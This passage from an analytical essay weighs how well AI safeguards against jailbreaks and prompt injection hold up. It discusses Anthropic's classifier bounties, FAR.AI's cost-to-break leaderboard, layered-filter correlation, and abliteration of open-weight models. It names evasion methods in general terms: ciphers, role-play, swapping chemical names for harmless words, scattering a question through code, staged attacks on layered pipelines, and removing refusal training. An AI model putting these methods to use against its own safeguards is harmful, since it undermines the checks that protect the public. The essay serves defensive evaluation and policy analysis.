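These results don't mean the deployer should switch the defenses off. The case for keeping a filter depends on what it blocks among people who try a few times and give up. The casual abuser in the first section's table makes one or two attempts, while the search needed a median of 13 even with no defense. The results also don't show how easily a successful attack would spread. The search looked for a separate attack in each scenario, and one that works on a particular calendar entry may be useless to anyone else. A universal jailbreak would be much worse, but it is harder to find than the attacks the search was looking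 for.

Most of the twelve defenses are research prototypes or small open filters, but the attacks also broke Google's Model Armor, a commercial product, with a 90% success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Separate evidence addresses whether the larger classifiers that Anthropic runs on its own models resist attacks for longer.

### When the user is the victim

Ten of the twelve results concern prompt injection, and some of the reasoning for defenses that make attacks take more effort applies to jailbreaks but not to prompt injection. A jailbreak writer needs an account with the developer, who can see his failed attempts and ban him. Someone who plants instructions in a web page may have no account, and he can practice on his own copy of the same product before he publishes the page. His victims never agreed to take part. If the attack works one time in a hundred and a million assistants read the page,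 it harms 10,000 people.

For this reason Willison calls 99% a failing grade in application security, and he doesn't expect reliable defenses any time soon. He prefers a rule Meta published in October 2025 that limits what a successful attack can do. It allows an AI assistant working without supervision at most two of three things in a session: exposure to untrusted material, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the power to change things or send messages outside.

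Nasr and colleagues left out some defenses in which the model plans its actions before it reads anything an attacker could have touched, because the design of these defenses would have blocked their attack in most of the scenarios. Such defenses work only for some tasks, make the assistant less useful, and may have weaknesses that nobody has looked for properly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that researchers still use fixed attacks to test most defenses that operate outside the model, much as they did with the earlier defenses just before those were broken.

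This solution has no close equivalent for jailbreaks. A company can make a planted instruction harmless by stopping its assistant from sending email, but a person who asks for a nerve agent recipe needs only the answer. That leaves the stricter measures from the first section, such as removing the capability or restricting access. The paper's direct evidence on misuse by users is that RPO and Circuit Breakers failed almost completely, but two academic defenses are a small sample from which to judge every safeguard a developer might use.

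## Anthropic's classifiers and the hours needed to get past them

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers began as a research defense and went into a commercial product about four months after the paper came out. People have spent thousands of hours attacking successive versions, so the classifiers offer better evidence on commercial safeguards than RPO or Circuit Breakers do. Most of the figures come from Anthropic.

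### From written rules to a filter

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to stop universal jailbreaks that would help a non-expert make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They focused on universal jailbreaks because a non-expert would need detailed, reliable answers at most of the many steps in making such a weapon.

The method starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules about what to allow and block. For chemical weapons, the allowed topics include high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, while the forbidden ones include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. Without the allowed topics, the classifiers would block far more harmless requests.

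Next, a language model without safety training writes requests in each category and answers them. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, while another program generates new attacks. Anthropic adds harmless material from contractors and trains two classifiers on the whole collection. If a new danger appears, staff can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real misuse.

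The input classifier checks the request. It is also trained to block attempts to agree on a code with the model, because a coded answer may look meaningless to a classifier that sees only the answer. The output classifier checks the answer after each token (a word or part of a word), because chat users see text as the model writes it and a check at the end would come too late. Each time, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold.

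Training compares the output classifier's estimate at each token with the label of the finished text. As training goes on, the highest estimate so far gradually replaces the current one, because in use a single estimate above the threshold ends the answer.

### The 2025 tests

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to break a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (cash rewards for reporting security flaws). About 183 actively participated over two months. The top reward was $15,000 for a single technique that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. The estimated total effort was 4,720 hours, with a range of roughly 3,200 to 7,400. The headline figure of over 3,000 hours comes from the bottom of that range.

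Nobody submitted a technique that got the model to answer all ten questions in even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. The testers knew how the system was built, and most could try again after learning which of their answers had passed. The result is therefore stronger evidence than a test with a fixed list of old jailbreaks would be.

But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, so no company could sell it. A filter that blocked everything would have passed the same test, which means passing it doesn't show that a defense is practical.

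Willison objected to the goal of a single universal jailbreak, since a technique that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Testers did find such techniques, and in nine of the 113 reports they got answers to more than six questions in at least half the detail. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because testers reworded questions until they were nearly harmless or drew out very long answers that happened to match the marking scheme. The most successful tester got six fully detailed answers across all of their reports.

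Sharma and colleagues also argue that partial success helps an attacker little in a long process. In their illustrative model, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. An attacker who needed detailed answers at all ten steps of a process would get them about 0.6% of the time. This figure rests on two strong assumptions about someone with months to spend, that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't fill the gaps from a textbook or another model.

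Anthropic then built a version that needed less computing, with rules for chemical weapons only, and ran an automated test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. Anthropic's post, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 86% of the prompts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased computing by 23.7%. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. This rise was not statistically significant, although Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable increase on chemistry questions.

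The 183 testers never attacked the system that has these modest drawbacks. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method with the broader rules from the human test, false positives came to about 1.74% of traffic. That is far below 44%, but more than four times the figure Anthropic publicized.

In February 2025, Anthropic put a version of its classifiers that guarded against chemical weapons questions online for a week and invited the public to attack it. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. For five days, nobody got answers to all eight questions. Four participants did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with something close to one. Successful techniques included ciphers, role-play and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

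The system therefore failed by the standard of the robustness view but did rather well by that of the cost-raising view, since one universal jailbreak took a crowd of volunteers most of a week. Anthropic points out that the contest was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. The contest was also harder in one respect, because a real attacker doesn't have to stop after seven days.

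### Into service with Claude Opus 4

Anthropic deployed the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, at first covering only biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but couldn't rule it out.

Anthropic said in its announcement that the new measures did not aim to stop narrow jailbreaks, misuse unrelated to weapons of mass destruction, or requests for single, commonly available facts such as the chemical formula of sarin. It also expected people to find new jailbreaks.

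Anthropic therefore added ways to find and fix jailbreaks. Slower but more accurate classifiers review conversations afterwards, a permanent bug bounty pays for universal jailbreaks, and outside firms watch forums and black markets for shared jailbreaks. When one is found, a language model writes many variations on it and Anthropic trains a classifier on them, aiming to finish within days to weeks. By launch, testers had found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic says it had identified fixes for them. Vetted organizations can get exemptions from some of the blocking.

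### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways past the earlier design. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a forbidden question through harmless computer code and tell the model to put them together, which fooled the input classifier. Or the attacker could have the model call the chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that saw only the answer.

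These tricks also made the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74% of a set of hard science questions right, but only 32% under one attack and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that somebody could find a third that lowers accuracy less.

Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It uses about 50% more compute than the earlier pair. To reduce this, they split the work into two stages. A lightweight check screens everything and passes anything suspicious to a better classifier.

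In the final version, the first-stage check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the internal signals that the model already produces while writing. It adds almost no computation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. For that traffic, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

| System | Computing cost (earlier pair = 100) | Testers' attempts | Serious breaks | Real traffic refused |
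|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with the probe first | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

A serious break here is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. The refusal figure for the final system comes from a month in which the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the background.

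The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. The paper's comparison with the 0.38% refusal rate of 2025 makes the improvement in refusals look larger than it is, because the earlier pair had already reached 0.073% and the final system refuses slightly more often than the two versions before it. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did.

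There is only weak evidence that the final system is harder to break. At the earlier pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious breaks, and at the exchange classifier's rate about 1.8. The final system's single break is encouraging, but a count this small could be due largely to luck. The rounds also differed in the model under attack and in some of the questions and rewards. Anthropic seems to have kept roughly the same strength at a small fraction of the cost, which matters because a cheap safeguard is easier to run on every model. Anthropic has since put classifiers on later models, including Claude Fable 5.

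Testers found four universal jailbreaks for the earlier pair, reporting an average of 27 hours for each. They found one for the exchange classifier after 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty program found one for either two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that outside experts broke the version without the probe, using automated tools and substantial effort. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak, and its one serious break took 30 hours.

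### What an hour of expert work measures

In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, getting past the safeguards against biological misuse took 10 minutes on the older of two models and more than 7 hours on the newer one, a 40-fold rise in effort.

The two figures measure different kinds of work. On the older model, 10 minutes was enough to find and apply a technique that was already public. On the newer one, the tester had to invent a technique, which took 7 hours. If the tester had posted it online, everybody else would have needed only minutes until the developer fixed the flaw.

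The hours needed to break a safeguard are still useful for comparing safeguards when the same people do the testing. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's work, reports that one model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The latest models from different developers took from about 30 minutes to 5 hours to break. He attributes the differences to how much companies invested in each area, since more capable models were only slightly harder to break.

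A developer's figure for the hours needed to get past its safeguards can therefore be accurate for biology but irrelevant to fraud. A safeguard that an expert can break in ten minutes may still stop a casual abuser who tries twice, and UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts. But it also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks, which a novice can copy, worked on some recent systems.

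Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". One difficulty is deciding whose hours to count. The 3,700 hours in Anthropic's public challenge include those of hundreds of people who made no progress. The 27-hour average counts only testers who succeeded, so it leaves out those who spent as long and failed. A skilled attacker should expect to need somewhere between 27 and 3,700 hours, which is a very wide range.

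Automated tools make hours of work an even vaguer measure, because an expert can leave a program running overnight and report only a few hours. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) warn in *STACK* that a time-limited exercise like Anthropic's could badly overestimate security. Davies adds that attackers have improved each time safeguards did, so a figure from 2025 may already be too high.

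The hours needed to find a jailbreak should also be compared with the time a developer takes to fix it. Thirty hours is about four working days, while Anthropic allows days to weeks to repair a flaw. If new flaws kept turning up at that pace, one full-time expert could find the next jailbreak before Anthropic had fixed the last one. Few fraudsters would go to that trouble when easier tools exist, but a state-backed team easily could. Against such a team, the classifiers need to be combined with monitoring that detects the search for jailbreaks and shuts down the accounts involved, a risk that testers in a bounty program don't face.

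UK AISI argues that strong safeguards on the leading models can delay access to dangerous abilities, giving governments and others time to prepare. The delay is temporary, because the cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly and dangerous abilities will eventually be available in unprotected models. Safeguards can provide this delay without being unbreakable, but only if working jailbreaks stay scarce.

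### What another layer adds

ARI calculated that five layers let through almost nothing, assuming that the layers fail independently. With three layers that each miss 10% of attacks, 0.1% get through if the failures are independent and 10% if all three miss the same attacks.

For two layers, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula:

Share that gets through = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

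Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each layer misses, and ρ is the correlation between their failures on the same prompts. If each layer misses 10%, the pair misses 1% when ρ is 0, 5.5% when ρ is 0.5, and 10% when ρ is 1. At a correlation of 0.5, the second layer therefore gives half the benefit it would if the failures were independent, which is still worth having if the layer costs little to run.

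In Anthropic's results, each added layer lowered the attack success rate. On a sample of prompts from the 2025 human test, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. So the output classifier stopped three in four of the attacks that the other layers missed.

Cunningham and colleagues also compared how different classifiers scored about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts. The probe's scores agreed with a separate classifier's less than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. This is plausibly because the probe uses the model's internal signals while the classifiers use the text. But nobody had written the recorded jailbreaks to evade both at once.

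However, an attack can get past the two-stage design by fooling only the probe, because it never reaches the second classifier if the probe's score stays low enough. Anthropic leaves a margin for this, since the probe passes on about 110 times as much traffic to the second classifier as the system finally blocks.

An attacker who knows a system has several layers of defense can also try to break them one at a time. On an open-source pipeline built at FAR.AI, McKenzie and colleagues found that a standard attack succeeded 0% of the time, a staged attack 71%, and a staged attack prepared without access to the target system 33%.

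Alotaibi and Ahmed (August 2026) tried to measure how much such layers fail together. They put seven safeguards around two small, older open models and attacked each safeguard separately with 100 harmful requests, using a program that adapted to that safeguard. On the main model, the pairs that left out the strongest safeguard had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65, which looks like a great deal of shared weakness.

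Some requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever safeguard is in place. To allow for this, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack repeatedly with no safeguard. The runs succeeded on much the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a measurably higher correlation. Most of the apparent overlap between safeguards thus reflects the requests and the attack, and whether the safeguards also share blind spots can't be determined from these data. Alotaibi and Ahmed stress that this result doesn't make the safeguards independent.

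In the same experiment, a separate model that screens requests and answers cut the success rate of attacks from 74% to 3%. Running the protected model on several slightly scrambled copies of each request and taking a vote cut it only to 65%. The other five safeguards made no clear difference. A filter for unnatural text blocked every prompt that ended in a known string of gibberish but none of the prompts that the program had written in fluent English.

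A different attack program, with about one-thirtieth of the search budget, got past the strong safeguard 19% of the time. A developer who had tested against only the first program would have estimated a miss rate of 3%.

Estimates made by combining the safeguards' separate results were too optimistic wherever the data allowed a comparison. Used together, the safeguards let through more attacks than estimated and refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with an estimate of 60%. Any one safeguard can block a request, so each new one can add false positives even if it stops no more attacks.

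These numbers come from small models with mostly off-the-shelf safeguards, so they shouldn't be applied to Claude, whose classifiers Anthropic trains on jailbreaks for a narrow set of topics. A developer could run the same test on any system by removing one layer, attacking what remains with more than one kind of attacker, and checking whether more attacks get through.

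## What it costs to break four leading models, and where attackers can go instead

Hours of expert effort are hard to compare between companies, because each company recruits its own testers and sets its own rules. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks against leading models from four companies and estimated in dollars what it would cost to break each one. The highest estimate was more than a hundred times the lowest, and an attacker can choose the model that is cheapest to break.

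### How FAR.AI ran the test

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) started from 67 jailbreak techniques, most of which they adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Some techniques disguise the request, for example as a missing chapter in a fictitious technical manual. Others give the model a role to play, claim a false authority, encode the text, or press for more detail after the first answer. These techniques mostly work in combination. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random from more than 100 million, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) put together another 500.

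They tried the attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests were technical questions with no stated motive, and half stated the harmful aim. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so an attack first had to succeed on four of eight requests in an area, and then on 12 of 24 others. Only attacks that passed both rounds were run on all 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak for a model and area if it succeeded on at least three quarters of the 72 requests.

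An answer counted as a success only if automatic graders found that it complied, was relevant, and contained at least half of the harmful details on a list written for that request. In a check against human judgments of 600 answers, the graders counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes but missed 23.6% of the real successes, so the jailbreak counts are probably too low.

### What each model cost to break

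| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert attacks | Average cost per jailbreak, random search | Cost of finding a first jailbreak, by area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206; none found in biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581; none found in biology |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 | None found |
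| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 | None found |

The average cost column shows the total spent on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks found. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost, shown in the other column, for someone who tries attacks in random order, drops any that do badly on eight requests, and stops at the first one that passes a full test. That attacker pays more than the average because he can't spread the cost of his search over dozens of jailbreaks.

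FAR.AI overstated one result in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* by writing that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every area. Its technical report counts a jailbreak as universal if it works in a single area, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models.

Skill made a large difference against the two weaker models. About 77% of the expert's attacks on Grok were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of random attacks. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 2%. The expert had not tuned the attacks to either model.

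The biology results show that the developers of the weaker models could have defended the other areas better. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on its successor, Grok 4.5, which was about as weak as before or weaker in the other areas. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, gives two reasons why biology is better defended. Developers started there because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and good safeguards take about a year to build. Dangerous knowledge is also easier to separate from legitimate knowledge in biology than in chemistry, where much of what someone needs to know to make a weapon has ordinary industrial uses.

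Some of the difference shows in how providers handled requests sent without a jailbreak. Google blocked nearly all biology requests before Gemini could answer, but none of the cyber requests. Anthropic blocked every request in every area. Such blocking can't fully explain the difference, though, since OpenAI blocked hardly any of the chemical requests and its model still resisted the attacks.

### What the $14,200 estimate leaves out

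FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had no successes from which to calculate a price. It used a statistical bound instead. Roughly,

Cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried per success × correction for near-duplicates

The correction is needed because ten jailbreaks that all rely on one trick are easier to miss, and easier to patch, than ten unrelated ones. Without any successes, the third factor is unknown, but it has a likely minimum. If 0.3% of possible combinations worked, the chance of finding no success in 1,000 random draws would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The researchers can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of combinations work, so an attacker would need to try at least 333 candidates on average. The $14,200 is the estimated cost of trying that many.

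An average can mislead when an attacker needs only one success. If the true share of tries that yield a universal jailbreak were just under 0.3%, an attacker would have about a 26% chance of finding one in the first 100 tries, which would cost roughly $4,300.

The estimate also can't be used to rank the models that withstood the attacks. Timm and colleagues report the same $14,200 for all five areas on Claude and GPT, and for biology on Grok and Gemini. Four models are unlikely to cost exactly the same to attack, so the figure probably reflects shared assumptions more than measurements of each model. When the researchers varied those assumptions, the dollar amounts changed a good deal, but the order of the models stayed the same. For instance, an attacker who skips the quick first check would pay up to $6,200 for a cyber jailbreak on Gemini, instead of $581.

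The most important omission is adaptive attacks, which learn from the model's responses. The researchers deliberately left them out because they are expensive to run across so many requests. The bound applies only to someone who draws at random from FAR.AI's pool of techniques. Gleave says that a determined expert can break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models within weeks, and another tester has reported success against GPT-5.6 Sol. At $100 an hour, three weeks of an expert's time would cost $12,000, so the true cost may be close to FAR.AI's number, though FAR.AI used a different method.

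Cisco, which sells network and security products, found that adaptive conversations can change the ranking of models. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), Cisco tested 15 models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker reframed the request after a refusal. Attacks on Claude models succeeded at rates in the low single digits with single prompts, and 11% to 16% in conversations. The success rate rose about ninefold for GPT-5.4, to nearly 25%, and from about 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro. These are rates for individual attacks, which are easier than universal jailbreaks, so they don't contradict FAR.AI's results, but they suggest that tests with fixed prompts understate how vulnerable even the better models are.

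FAR.AI's dollar figures include only the fees for using the model, not the cost of labor, building the tools or replacing banned accounts. Gleave considers bans a weak obstacle for now because resellers sell new accounts cheaply. He suggests a minimum deposit, which would make attackers lose money with each banned account without requiring customers to prove who they are.

The researchers also didn't check whether the answers were accurate. A jailbreak can make a model less capable, and Gleave cites an experiment at ETH Zurich in which accuracy fell by as much as 92%. He also cites newer work by Anthropic researchers that found almost no loss in recent models, and concludes that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

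### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI turned its test into the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under version 1.0, no known or easily discovered attack built from the listed techniques should reliably get a model to give usable help with cyberattacks or with the four kinds of weapon in the test. The standard is deliberately modest. A model that fails it can be broken with techniques that other companies already stop, but passing doesn't show that a model is secure.

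Among the defenses developers can choose, Timm and colleagues recommend filters on requests and answers, monitors that read the model's internal signals, and monitors that read its reasoning (the notes a model writes before it answers). If Gleave could have only one, he would choose the reasoning monitors. He finds that testers can usually jailbreak a model, but that it is very hard to keep the model from writing about the harmful request in its reasoning, where a monitor can catch it.

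Under this standard, as in the robustness view, a model fails if any listed attack works reliably, however many others don't. But the model only has to resist cheap attacks, which is the goal of the cost-raising view. This makes the standard practical as a condition for, say, a government contract, because a tester can show for a few hundred dollars that a model fails.

Developers can also train their models against a published standard. FAR.AI shared its full findings with the companies before publication, and the 100 million combinations would make good training material. A model trained on them might pass easily while remaining vulnerable to other attacks. FAR.AI plans to update the standard as attacks change, and the standard's usefulness will depend on how quickly it does so.

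### Measuring attacks in computing operations

The dollar cost of an attack depends on what a company charges for its model. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes counting the arithmetic operations an attack requires. In its example, two models both produce a defamatory article within ten attempts, one on the first try and the other on the tenth. Both have a 100% attack success rate, but the second took ten times the effort.

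They added up the operations used by the target model, any model that helped write the attack, and the model that judged whether it worked. Then they found how much computing an attack needed to succeed on half of the requests. They compared attacks on three sizes of an open model, Qwen2.5, including one that tries ready-made templates and one that uses gradients to search for a string of gibberish. The table shows the smallest and largest sizes.

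| Attack | Model size (billions of parameters) | Trillions of operations to reach 50% success | Success within ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.5 | 8.2 | 99% |
| Templates | 7 | 22.8 | 94% |
| Gradients | 0.5 | 20.0 | 99% |
| Gradients | 7 | 399.7 | 73% |

Judged by success rates, the larger model is slightly better protected against templates and somewhat better protected against gradients. Breaking it takes 20 times as much computation as breaking the smaller model with gradients, but less than three times as much with templates. An attacker who can choose will use templates, so the smaller increase is the relevant one.

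Safety training had mixed effects too. An extra round on the model Qwen3-4B raised the compute needed for a template attack from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion operations, but it also raised the gradient attack's success rate from 36% to 67%. Attacks on the retrained model took about five times as much compute for harassment, the highest of the harm categories, as for cybercrime, the lowest.

These costs are all tiny. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that the gradient attack took between 3 and 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or one to three minutes per request. Making an attack 20 times as expensive won't deter anyone if it still costs a few cents. The experiments covered only open models with up to 8 billion parameters and didn't include attacks adapted to a particular defense, so they provide little evidence about a product like Claude. The method could still help a company check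 whether a new safeguard has made the cheapest attack more expensive.

On the cost-raising view, either kind of cost figure is more useful than a success rate, which depends on how many attempts the tester allowed and isn't in the same unit as anything the attacker cares about. A fraudster who expects to make $5,000 from a jailbroken model can compare that with $58 or $14,200, and so can the developer trying to deter him. A cost figure also goes directly into the attacker's side of Florêncio and Herley's profit condition for attacks on internet users. On the robustness view, neither kind of figure settles the matter, because a defense should hold at any price, or nearly any.

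A price is less informative about attackers who don't want money, and about anyone who copies a jailbreak that somebody else paid to find.

### Moving to another model

Suppose Claude refuses to help and Grok doesn't. The harm that Anthropic's safeguard prevents depends on how many of the people it stops go elsewhere and how much they can do there:

Share of harm prevented = 1 − (share who move × harm they do there, as a fraction of what they would have done)

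Some invented numbers show how much a safeguard's benefit can vary when attackers switch models. If 30% of casual abusers switch to an equally good model, the safeguard still prevents 70% of the harm. If 90% of professional fraudsters do, it prevents 10%. If every state-backed hacker switches, but to a model only 40% as useful to them, it prevents 60%. Displacement therefore weakens the case for safeguards most where attackers are persistent and many models can do the task, and matters less where attackers give up quickly or need the very best model.

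FAR.AI points out that switching models may also be risky, because an attacker who tries one after another may attract the attention of security staff before finding one that complies. But each company sees only the attempts on its own model, so detection works much better if companies tell one another about suspicious customers.

How much one company's safeguards raise an attacker's costs depends on other companies' safeguards. Of the four models in the table, Grok had the cheapest universal jailbreak for chemical weapons, at $102. If SpaceXAI matched the best safeguards, an attacker would go to Gemini and pay $307. If Google then matched them too, the cheapest jailbreak would cost more than $14,200. The two companies would have done similar work, but SpaceXAI's would add only $205 to the attacker's bill, while Google's would add nearly $14,000. Google's work would have this effect only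 because Anthropic and OpenAI had already done theirs.

Any company could therefore argue that its safeguards achieve little while a competitor's are weak, but if every company acted on that argument, none would have safeguards. This is a good reason for a common minimum standard, which the four models already come close to having in biology.

The displacement argument also appears in how companies rate jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has published a draft scale for jailbreaks used in cyberattacks. Like Anthropic's draft scale, it gives a jailbreak a score of zero if other tools work just as well, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. For example, help with flooding a website with traffic scores zero because criminals can already buy it on black markets or get it from models with fewer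 safeguards. The claim that weaker models could match the disputed output of Claude Fable 5 uses the same reasoning.

This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to fix first. It is less suited to deciding which safeguards are worth having, because one company's weak safeguards make a jailbreak of another company's model look less serious. A company could improve its ratings by waiting for a careless competitor to match its model's capabilities.

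### Models that anyone can download

The calculation for four hosted models doesn't cover open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. As the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* explains, the developer of a closed model can update or withdraw it and can see who is using it for what. Once someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer, the developer can't filter their requests, ban them or take the model back.

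That leaves refusal training, which users can remove. One method, called abliteration, compares the model's internal signals on harmful and harmless requests, finds the pattern associated with refusing, and cancels it. Another briefly retrains the model on examples of compliance. Only one person has to do this, because they can then publish the altered model for others to download. The Combating Terrorism Center reports that a pilot test of how models respond to terrorist misuse found almost no guardrails on abliterated models.

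Open-weight models are easy to break even without such changes. Davies says they are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. FAR.AI has left open-weight models off the first leaderboard while it works out a fair standard for them.

Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to write most of the harmful requests in the leaderboard's test. They also had it answer those requests, and used its answers to list the harmful details that graders looked for. In effect, the leaderboard counts a jailbreak as successful if the model gives about half of the relevant details that a downloadable model already gave. Nobody checked whether DeepSeek's answers were correct, and Claude's might be much better.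 But the test can't measure that difference, which is what the strong safeguards on Claude protect.

Attackers can retrain hosted models as well as downloaded ones when the developer lets customers retrain a model on their own examples. FAR.AI reports on its research page *Red-Teaming & Evaluation* that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic fully complied with dangerous requests after such attacks. A developer can withdraw that service or screen the examples, but it can't do either for a model someone has downloaded.

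### Filtering the training data

If users can remove a model's refusals, a developer might instead keep the model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered out text about weapons-relevant biology from the training data, then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Filtering did not reduce the models' performance on unrelated subjects.

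The researchers tested how easily an attacker could restore the missing knowledge by retraining the filtered models on text related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The models still substantially resisted relearning it. Less than a tenth as much retraining had been enough to break safeguards added after training.

*Risk Under Pressure* measures attacks by the computing operations they need, which allows a rough comparison. Processing 300 million tokens while training a model of this size takes about 12 million trillion operations, some 31,000 times what the gradient attack needed to reach 50% success on a single request to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. One modern graphics processor could still do this in several days. The comparison overstates the filter's protection a little, because an attacker has to retrain a model only once, while the gradient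 attack needs a new search for each request. But the retraining had not fully succeeded when the researchers stopped, so full success would take more operations.

Filtering did not stop the model from using the missing facts when researchers put them in the prompt, as a search tool might. Someone who has the right scientific papers can therefore still get a filtered model's help in understanding them. That help is less useful than help from a model trained on the subject, which can also point out what the person has overlooked, but the gap in the defense is hard to close without making the model worse at reading.

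The method also works better for some dangers than others. Knowledge of particular pathogens is fairly separate from other subjects, but harmful software overlaps with ordinary programming. Gleave observes that writing a rootkit (a program that hides an intruder's presence) is not very different from writing part of an operating system. If a developer removed everything useful to hackers, the model could hardly program.

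OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, its open-weight model, but most developers have not adopted the method. Gleave says this is because nobody wants to experiment with the most expensive stage of making a model. He estimates that FAR.AI could retrain a close copy of one of Nvidia's smaller open models for about $100,000, and a 120-billion-parameter one for about $2 million. These sums are modest for a large developer, and filtering is one of the few safeguards that still works after a model is downloaded.

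### What a few months are worth

UK AISI argues that safeguards still buy time. The argument works because the most capable models are usually closed, so an attacker who has to use another model gets a less advanced one. In the interview, Gleave estimated that other developers were three to six months behind OpenAI. He was talking about AI developers in general, and the best open-weight models could be further behind.

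A lag of this kind is worth more than a single delay of a few months because it applies to each new ability. If the lag is six months, an ability that appears in the leading models in January reaches attackers in July, and one that appears in July reaches them the following January. Attackers catch up only if progress slows or an open-weight developer takes the lead.

How much the months help depends on what defenders do with them. When a model finds flaws in widely used software, its developer can use the delay to warn the people who maintain it, and three months may be enough to write and install the fixes. Gleave says that some hospitals take more than a year to install them. With a six-month lag, attackers would have their tools for at least the second half of that period. He is more hopeful about computer security than biology in the long run, because programmers can rewrite software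 to remove whole classes of flaws, and nobody can do the same for the human body. A delay in biology is useful mainly for preparing vaccines, tests and controls on materials.

Being six months behind the newest model matters very little for misuse that existing open-weight models already do well. A scam email written by last year's model, for example, is probably good enough. For such misuse, the safeguards on the newest model mainly stop people who don't know about the alternatives or can't be bothered to use them.

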